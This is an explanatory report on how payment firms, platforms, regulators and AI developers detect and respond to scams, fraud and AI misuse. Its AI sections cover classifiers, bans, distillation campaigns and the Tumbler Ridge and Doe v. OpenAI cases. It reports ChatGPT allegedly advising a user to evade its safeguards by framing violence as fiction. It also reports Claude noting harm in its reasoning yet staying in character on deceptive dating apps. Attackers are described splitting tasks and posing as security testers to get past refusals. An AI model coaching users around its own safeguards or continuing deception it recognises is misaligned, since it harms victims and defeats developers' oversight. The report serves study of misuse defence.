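Such processors did appear. McCoy (2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators" that specialised in handling card payments for counterfeit shops, and says they became essential to the shops' profits as trademark owners increased the pressure. The pressure therefore did not stop all card payments to these shops, though the sellers' need for specialists suggests that it was hurting them.

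When vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee, lost access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin. Its customers adapted less readily. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) used the service's leaked database to follow users from July 2014 to July 2016 and found that those who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. The database cannot show whether they went to a competitor. More people are now used to cryptocurrency, so cutting off PayPal might be less effective today.

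### Refunds in the UK

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. Before then, a bank that held a scammer's account had little financial reason to investigate warnings about it, because the loss fell on the victim or the victim's bank.

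Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year mainly with 2023. It estimates that the value of APP scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
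| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to scams paid abroad, per year | £21 million | £60 million |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, per year | £59 million | £153 million |

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no control group. Its best evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with more fraud had more to lose under the new rule, which fits the idea that liability changed their behaviour.

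However, extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. If one gang had used a small payment firm heavily in 2023 and then moved on, the firm's figures would have improved even if it had done nothing. Interviews make it more plausible that liability had an effect. One firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holding high-risk payments.

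UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that losses to these scams rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. This seems to contradict Frontier, but the two count losses differently. If a victim pays a fake investment firm in March 2024 and discovers the fraud in September 2025, UK Finance counts the loss when the bank closes the claim, probably in 2025, even though the payment came before the rule. Frontier goes by the payment date and includes only scams reported within six months, so it excludes this case. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about investment fraud, where UK Finance recorded a 40% increase in losses.

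Some scammers may also have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Scams paid abroad rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net reduction in fraud was £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million a year that firms spent on additional controls and administration. The rule would cost more than it saved if it caused more than 44–74% of the increase, depending on how much firms spent. Frontier could not estimate the share. It also expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, in which case the true saving is larger.

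A bank that has to pay refunds may become too suspicious of honest customers. Frontier found that stronger controls had made some payments more cumbersome, but found limited evidence of serious wider harm. In 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* announced a consultation, due by the end of the year, on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

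Social media companies do not share the cost of these refunds, although 66% of the cases start online. In one week in November 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, found 1,052 illegal financial ads on Meta's platforms. Advertisers the regulator had already reported to Meta placed 56% of them, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*. Meta replied that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. Britain will not be able to fine platforms over paid scam ads until 2027 at the earliest.

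### Identity checks in Taiwan

Since 30 November 2024, Taiwan has required Google, YouTube, Line, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers' identities. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that the government's own scans suggest a very large improvement.

| Ads detected per week | Peak in 2024 | Average in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected investment scams | 77,484 | 388 |
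| Impersonation scams | 38,139 | 670 |

Identity checks alone probably did not achieve this. Even the largest immediate cut in Meta's tests, 29%, would have left about 55,000 of the 77,484 investment ads. The effect could have grown later as banned advertisers found it harder to return under new names. Taiwan also scanned ads with AI, shared information about scams with the platforms and told Meta to respond to reports within 24 hours. In September 2024 it opened a website where the public could report scams. By July 2026 the site had received 1,105,170 reports, and officials had confirmed fraud in 49% of them.

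The fall looks steeper because it is measured from the worst week on record. The government also counts only the ads its scans detect, so the number drops if scammers learn to disguise their ads. Platforms can lower such a count too. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes how Meta's staff in Japan repeated the searches that regulators used and deleted the scam ads they found. As Meta pointed out, this did remove those ads, but it also made the search results look cleaner than the rest of the platform. Reuters lists several places where Meta later used this tactic, and Taiwan is not among them.

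Victims' losses would be a better measure. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an article from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, reports that losses from online scams in Taiwan fell by 50% in the first year of the wider anti-fraud campaign. That fall is large but far smaller than the 99% drop in detected investment ads, and it cannot be credited to identity checks alone.

### Australia's 28-day protection

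Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to act on suspicion that falls short of proof. Their duty begins when they have "actionable scam intelligence". The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) explains this as anything that raises a reasonable suspicion of a scam, and a customer's report can be enough.

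Acting on suspicion can get a company sued. If a bank holds a payment that turns out to be genuine, the customer can complain that it ignored their instructions. The new law therefore gives companies a safe harbour when they temporarily disrupt suspicious activity. To qualify, according to Mondaq's *The New Scams Prevention Framework*, a company must act in good faith, comply with the framework and take proportionate, reversible steps. Unlike the American safe harbour, it covers holding a customer's money.

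The protection lasts for at most 28 days after the company forms a reasonable suspicion. If a reviewer leaves the flag unread for 20 of those days, a hold has only eight days of protection left. Failing to investigate within 28 days may break the law, according to Dundas Lawyers. This discourages a company from freezing an account and forgetting about it. But the safe harbour, which protects the company, does nothing for an honest customer who misses a rent payment during the hold.

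Nobody yet knows whether Australia's framework for preventing scams works, because most of its duties start on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from the financial regulator ASIC. Companies will then face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach. Researchers can compare later losses with the A$2.03 billion that Australians reported losing to scams in 2024, a figure cited by the national audit office (ANAO). In July 2026 the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* called the government's proposed rules "weak and confusing".

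One small test suggests that the prospect of fines matters. A Reuters reporter submitted the same suspicious ad, promising returns of 10% a week, in Britain and Australia. Meta ran the ad in Britain but blocked it in Australia, where it asked for proof that a regulator had authorised the advertiser. Meta attributed this to improved checks in Australia. Meta could therefore catch the ad, but one ad in each country is too few to establish how often it does so or whether the prospect of fines was the reason.

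### What the successes have in common

The more successful measures took away something that abusers could not easily replace. A scammer can get a new email address for free, but finding another bank that will process card payments or replacing a jailed partner takes longer. Identity checks should help for the same reason, as long as fake documents are expensive or hard to get.

Where early warnings led to effective action, somebody with the power to act also had a reason to keep acting. Microsoft was losing sales, and British banks had to pay refunds. Without such a reason, progress can be brief, as it was in Meta's crackdown on banned ads from China.

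Action was less effective when it covered only one organisation or market. Michael Smith could still earn other royalties after one organisation stopped paying him, and advertisers whom Meta blocked in Taiwan reached more users elsewhere. The companies pursuing 3ve avoided this problem by acting together, but coordinating took them months.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The payment studies followed sellers and customers through actual disruptions, which makes them more informative than a comparison of national totals, but they lacked randomly chosen control groups. The account of 3ve comes largely from the companies that stopped it, and companies have little reason to publish accounts of frauds that they watched for a year and then lost track of.

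The evidence on the national rules is mostly correlational. A regulator could learn more by first applying the rules to a randomly chosen half of the firms and comparing them with the rest, though scammers might move to the firms not yet covered. Australia's main duties begin on the same day for all three industries, so its evaluators will have much the same difficulty as Frontier did in Britain.

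## How do AI developers detect misuse and choose a response?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see what customers ask their models to write or do, which sometimes includes plans that nobody has carried out yet. A developer can therefore get a warning earlier than a bank that sees a payment or a platform that sees a finished scam ad. But most people who ask about weapons, viruses or hacking have an innocent reason, and the developer seldom learns what they did with the answer.

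### From classifier to ban

The first check is usually automatic. A classifier is software that sorts messages into categories, such as harmless or possibly violent. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a conversation, and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images.

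After the software flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer looks at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones.

Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a smaller group of investigators, who rate the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, method and time of an attack. Most bans for violence do not lead to a referral to police. OpenAI also made no referral when it banned the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

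Developers can also choose milder responses. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on access, and says the choice depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can warn or suspend users as well as ban them. Google uses classifiers, protections built into its Gemini models, and account closures.

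The mildest response is for the model to refuse a single request. A wrongful refusal usually delays an honest user by a few minutes, so refusing can require far less evidence than a ban. An ad platform can similarly reject a single ad, but a model's refusal can stop the abuser from getting the tool in the first place.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The company doesn't break the total down by reason. The total can include accounts of people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so it is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous. Networks of fraudulent accounts may explain much of the increase.

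Software must make most of these decisions, because Anthropic would have needed about 1,900 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each account it banned. The company can study a smaller group much more closely. For an analysis of cyber misuse, it summarised the activity of 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found and that it had banned over a year.

Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure measures how many bans were wrong, because wrongly banned users may switch to another company's model instead of appealing.

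Hash matching needs less judgment than interpreting a written question about a weapon, because a match with a known illegal image is strong evidence whatever the user says about it. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the CyberTipline, and 84% of them came from matches with known images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports. The companies differ in how many users they have and how many images those users upload, so the higher total doesn't mean that OpenAI's users are worse.

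### When one user in 100,000 is dangerous

Suppose a service has one million users, and ten of them are planning serious violence. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. On average, it will flag 9.9 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones. A flagged user has roughly a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though the classifier is 990 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 990).

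Banning everyone the classifier flags would punish about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one. Reporting them all to police would overwhelm officers with false leads. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from one harmless user in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

People can narrow the list instead. Suppose a reviewer who reads the whole account recognises 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly suspects 2% of the harmless ones. An investigator then checks linked accounts and public information for the users the reviewer suspected, recognises 90% of the dangerous ones, and wrongly suspects 5% of the harmless ones.

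| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Chance that a user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the account review | 8.9 | 20 | 31% |
| After the investigation | 8.0 | 1 | 89% |

The three checks clear almost every harmless user but miss two of the ten dangerous ones. If the developer sends police only the accounts left after all three checks, it should keep some watch on the 20 or so accounts that the investigator cleared, because about one of them belongs to a dangerous user.

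At $20 each, the first round of reviews would cost about $20,000, or $2,300 for each dangerous user the reviewers recognise. For a service with 500 million users, the round would cost about $10 million. A large developer can afford that once a year, but daily rounds would cost $3.7 billion a year. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users per year or per day.

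The 99% in this example is also hard to establish. If a developer knows of only ten real cases to test on, a classifier that normally catches 75% of cases still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Developers can also test with invented conversations, but real attackers may write differently.

### An espionage campaign and a ten-day investigation

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions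 in each attack.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by splitting the job into small tasks that looked innocent and by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Real security firms make the same claim, so on its own it is weak evidence, as Michael Smith's denials were. But a genuine tester should have the client's permission, so a reviewer can check the claim by asking the client.

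Anthropic started investigating as soon as it detected the activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity.

Ten days is fast compared with the eleven and a half months Facebook took to remove the fake supporters in Honduras. But the attackers' software sometimes made several requests per second, and even at one per second it could make 864,000 in ten days. The ten days also exclude any time the group spent working before Anthropic noticed it.

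Google and White Ops let the 3ve advertising fraud run for months while they mapped it. The attackers in Anthropic's case were stealing private data, a theft that can't be undone, so banning each account immediately was probably better even if it warned the other attackers. Some of the affected organisations could also have used the notices to look for intruders still in their systems.

Sometimes a suspicious account belongs to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model at the owner's expense. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the developer should cancel the key and warn its owner, who may not know about the theft. A ban alone would punish the victim and might leave the break-in undiscovered.

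### Thousands of accounts that copy one model

A developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Many companies do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

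That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Each request also looked ordinary on its own. The abuse was detectable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in synchronised patterns. Adding up the plays could have exposed Smith's bots in the same way.

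Bans did not stop the copying. By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so that it can act against all its accounts at once. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that don't provide it.

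The copiers also learned from blocked requests. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's internal reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Acting against a whole network can affect people who had no part in the copying, because some networks resell access to Claude and mix the copiers' requests with those of other customers. These other customers may be breaking Anthropic's rules on where people can use Claude, but that is a much less serious violation.

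All these attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the cases to argue for American limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence includes internet addresses and technical records that outsiders mostly cannot check. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models. Google's report supports Anthropic's claim that the practice is common, but not its claims about particular companies.

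### What happens outside the chat

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. It said the accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claims to be based in Israel and publishes an index favourable to Russia. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments that were mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic clues to their origin. That instruction is suspicious, but many honest people writing in a second language also want to sound like native speakers.

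ChatGPT wrote the operators' social media posts but not the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The investigators could not have learned this from the chats, which mainly showed people promoting an institute.

Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000–20,000 followers each. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute. The bans took away a writing tool, but OpenAI could not close the website or the Telegram channels.

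Some users tell a chatbot things that a social network would have to infer from their accounts' behaviour. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. The reports explained the group's goals and how it planned to keep its fake accounts from being caught.

Misuse can be hard to detect from a single conversation when the deception happens outside it, as it did in a network of dating apps. The apps advertised real people, but about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude-powered characters. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay app, and no single conversation revealed that paying customers thought they were talking to humans.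 In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character. A developer could flag such reasoning for a reviewer. Anthropic later banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers, Apple and Google.

Google has a wider view of misuse because it also investigates break-ins for clients. Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports, the latest published in November 2026, cover misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Its May 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google believes they used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but probably not Gemini, so closing Gemini accounts would not have helped. Google instead warned the software's maker, and the warning may have prevented the attack.

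| | Ad platform | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually sees | The ad and the account that paid for it | Payments and the customer's verified identity | Requests, answers and sometimes a plan |
| Often misses | What happens after someone responds to the ad | What a payment was really for | What the user does with the answer |
| Can stop | The ad or the advertiser | The payment or the account | The answer or the account |
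| Where a banned abuser can go | Another platform | Another bank | Another model, including one on their own computer |

A ban by an AI developer is less effective than a ban by a bank because anyone can download some capable models and run them privately, where no developer sees the requests.

### Research, fiction and crime

A novelist, a historian and a person planning an attack may all ask how a past attacker avoided the police. Abusers use this ambiguity as cover. OpenAI has seen people present sexual abuse of children as fiction or roleplay, though its rules forbid it even in fiction. Google's investigators found that malicious users, like everyone else, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. A single technical question is therefore little evidence of whether a user is malicious.

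Biology is especially difficult because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins. Most of this work had a stated medical aim, but the programmes raised concerns about weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through by design, because the company built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge original research by experts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work.

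Anthropic banned these accounts for evading its geographic restrictions. That rule was easier to apply because it didn't require proving what the researchers intended, just as Google could refuse to charge for a double-click without proving fraud. But the rule doesn't cover a researcher who does the same work in a permitted country. For the most advanced biological work, Anthropic therefore proposes to give access only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It would then rely on confirming who a user is rather than detecting bad intent in a chat, though a legitimate scientist could still misuse the access.

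A broad search can also produce many innocent results. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### When the developer keeps no records

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their requests and answers. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect its clients. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but a reviewer who receives a flag a week later may have no earlier conversation to read. Without stored conversations, a reviewer would find it very difficult to reconstruct the espionage group's small, innocent-looking tasks.

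Anthropic reports that some users abused this arrangement to avoid scrutiny. It argues that developers need to keep some data to identify misuse of their most advanced biology tools. Developers could compromise by storing only the requests that a classifier flags, but this fails when each request looks harmless on its own. Keeping all requests for a short time would help investigators more, but it would expose honest customers if someone stole or misused the data.

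Deletion also limits what police can find later. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests lets US authorities ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90. Without such a request, the records may be deleted before police look for them, and police seldom know that they should ask. OpenAI reported receiving 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. Anthropic received none in the second half of 2025. A warning about a planned attack will therefore usually reach police only if the developer sends it.

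### Do AI developers profit from misuse?

An AI developer has less reason than an ad platform to protect a single dangerous customer. Banning a subscriber who pays $20 a month loses the company $240 a year. Beijing Tengze, by contrast, was one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers. A copying network can be a much bigger customer than a single subscriber, but it may pay with stolen cards, and its work helps a competitor.

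The cost of reviews is a greater problem. In the rare-event example, the developer would spend $2,300 on first reviews for each dangerous user it recognised, about ten times what that user pays in a year. This is cheap if it prevents a killing, but most victims are not customers, so, as with scam ads, the developer bears little of the harm it fails to prevent. It may also lose honest customers if it refuses too many requests or stores more of their data than its competitors do.

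Developers have the strongest commercial reason to investigate when they are the victims, as with model copying. JPMorgan similarly acted on its doubts about Madoff when its own money was at risk. This self-interest may also influence which cases developers publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered campaigns against American AI data centres and technology policy, one of which was linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI found that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention. The report may still be accurate, but the cases a developer publishes are a poor guide to which kinds of misuse do the most harm.

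## What happened after OpenAI flagged users as possibly violent?

Two cases have made public how OpenAI handled warnings about violent users. Both involve individuals rather than bots, so neither is automated abuse, but they are useful because AI developers seldom reveal how they decide whether to dismiss a flag, ban an account or tell the police. In the first case, OpenAI banned a user without telling the police, and she later killed eight people. In the second, according to a lawsuit, OpenAI banned a man, restored his account, and then took no visible action when the woman he was stalking asked for help.

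### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Employees reviewed the account to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

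Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, according to a police spokesman in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. It therefore seems to have had information linking that account to her, but its software had not made the link.

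O'Leary wrote her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would report the June account if the company discovered it today. But anyone who applies the new criteria to that account already knows what its owner did. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't recognise the file would see it mixed with those of other users banned for violence, and say which ones they would refer.

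O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work probably started before the shooting. She did not mention any recheck of accounts the company had banned under the older criteria. If the looser criteria were already in use by the autumn, a recheck might have led to a referral while Van Rootselaar was still alive.

### Who decided against a referral?

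The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, in a statement quoted in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated the question and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold.

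Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The victims' lawyers now allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled OpenAI's investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

| Question | OpenAI's account | Press reports | Plaintiffs' allegations |
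|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the software flag her? | Misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" | She described scenarios of gun violence | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did the reviewers think? | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral | Some wanted to tell the police | They saw a credible threat to real people and urged a referral |
| Who made the decision? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Company leaders | Lehane or someone under him, with the approval of Sam Altman, the chief executive |

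Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns play no part. The statements NPR quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

The answer affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If the investigators found that the case did not meet a strict rule, the rule was the problem, and looser criteria should help. If they recommended a referral and an executive refused, looser criteria might change nothing, because an executive could refuse again. A written recommendation from June 2025 would settle much of this dispute.

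The requirement that a threat be both credible and imminent is also questionable. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a fully informed reviewer might have said in June that it was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call that officers must respond to immediately, but less sensible for a warning they could investigate over the following weeks, when they would have more time to prevent an attack. OpenAI still used the word "imminent" in April 2026 when describing its rule for notifying police, according to NPR (2026).

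### What is known about the chats

In autumn 2026, Mother Jones published two articles about Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The first reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that this article did not describe its sources. The second article, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later suggested improvements.

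If the first article is right, ChatGPT itself supplied the excuse that the shooting she described was only a story. The fictional framing would then have misled any reviewer who treated it as evidence of innocence.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures do not contradict the magazine's account, because a model can refuse 1,800 requests and still give dangerous answers to others. The total number of requests would make the figures more informative, since 1,800 refusals would be 90% of 2,000 requests but less than 4% of 50,000.

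The 1,800 refusals also help the plaintiffs in one respect. Each may have been the right response to a single message, but few ordinary users would receive so many, and a developer can count refusals by user. However, the requests may have concerned several subjects, and OpenAI's figure does not separate refusals before the June ban from later ones.

The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a series of safety responses, she wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards had become more frustrating for her, but it also suggests that refusing a dangerous user can send them to a service with no record of the earlier flags.

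The public may soon be able to check some of these claims, because on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted chats secret. The company had cited Canadian privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and an American law on the disclosure of electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

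Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and arguments publicly on 8 December, without the names of third parties or practical advice on making weapons. The two sides are still negotiating over the complete chat logs. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Depending on when the user disclosed this, reviewers may have had more to consider than violent scenarios.

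### The man who got his account back

The second case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, began in April 2026 in a California state court. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), a request for an emergency order, gives Doe's version of events. Edelson PC also represents Tumbler Ridge victims.

| Date | What happened, according to Doe |
|---|---|
| About 28 August 2025 | OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity |
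| Soon afterwards | It rejected his appeal after what it called a careful review, then restored his account the next day and apologised for the inconvenience |
| 13 November 2025 | She told OpenAI that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her |
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more |
| January 2026 | Police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon |
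| 8 April 2026 | A court dismissed the charges because the state had delayed his transfer to a mental health facility, and he went free |

The reason OpenAI changed its mind about the appeal is not public. The second reviewer may have been right about the weapons. According to Doe, the man believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. A classifier could mistake strange medical writing for work on a biological or chemical weapon. One of his chats was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who read the exhibits, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the title probably referred to a theory about sleep apnea in pregnant women, though he called this guesswork.

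Even if the alarm about weapons was false, he could still have been harming Doe. She says he was already distributing the reports about her and that, soon after regaining his account, he sent one to OpenAI's safety team. A reviewer who checked only whether the weapons accusation was correct could clear him and overlook the abuse she describes.

Her complaint in November should have been easier to act on than a flag from software. She named the man, described what he was doing and gave OpenAI something to look for. If the reports were in his chats, they would have confirmed her account without OpenAI having to rely on her word or his. The earlier ban was another reason to look closely, even if OpenAI had been right to reverse it.

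OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless "the situation" means his release from custody. In its public response to the lawsuit, OpenAI also stressed its work with clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers in sensitive moments, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

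On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. The company argued that such an order could violate the man's right to free speech. Volokh shared this concern, partly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody had heard his side. OpenAI could have closed the account voluntarily without raising any constitutional problem.

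### Is there a duty to warn?

People in the United States usually have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request, but released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

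California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A later California law limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

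OpenAI argues that it has no duty to warn police, because it is not a psychotherapist. It made this argument in a motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, filed weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess them and treats a limited number of people, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may know a user only through text.

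The comparison has some basis, though. Some people confide in ChatGPT much as they would in a therapist, and in June 2025 OpenAI employees reviewed Van Rootselaar's account to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI also uses mental health experts to assess difficult cases. The case involving Van Rootselaar is weaker under *Tarasoff* if she never named an intended victim, and O'Leary's explanation of the new criteria suggests she did not. *Doe* is stronger on this point because the alleged victim identified herself to OpenAI.

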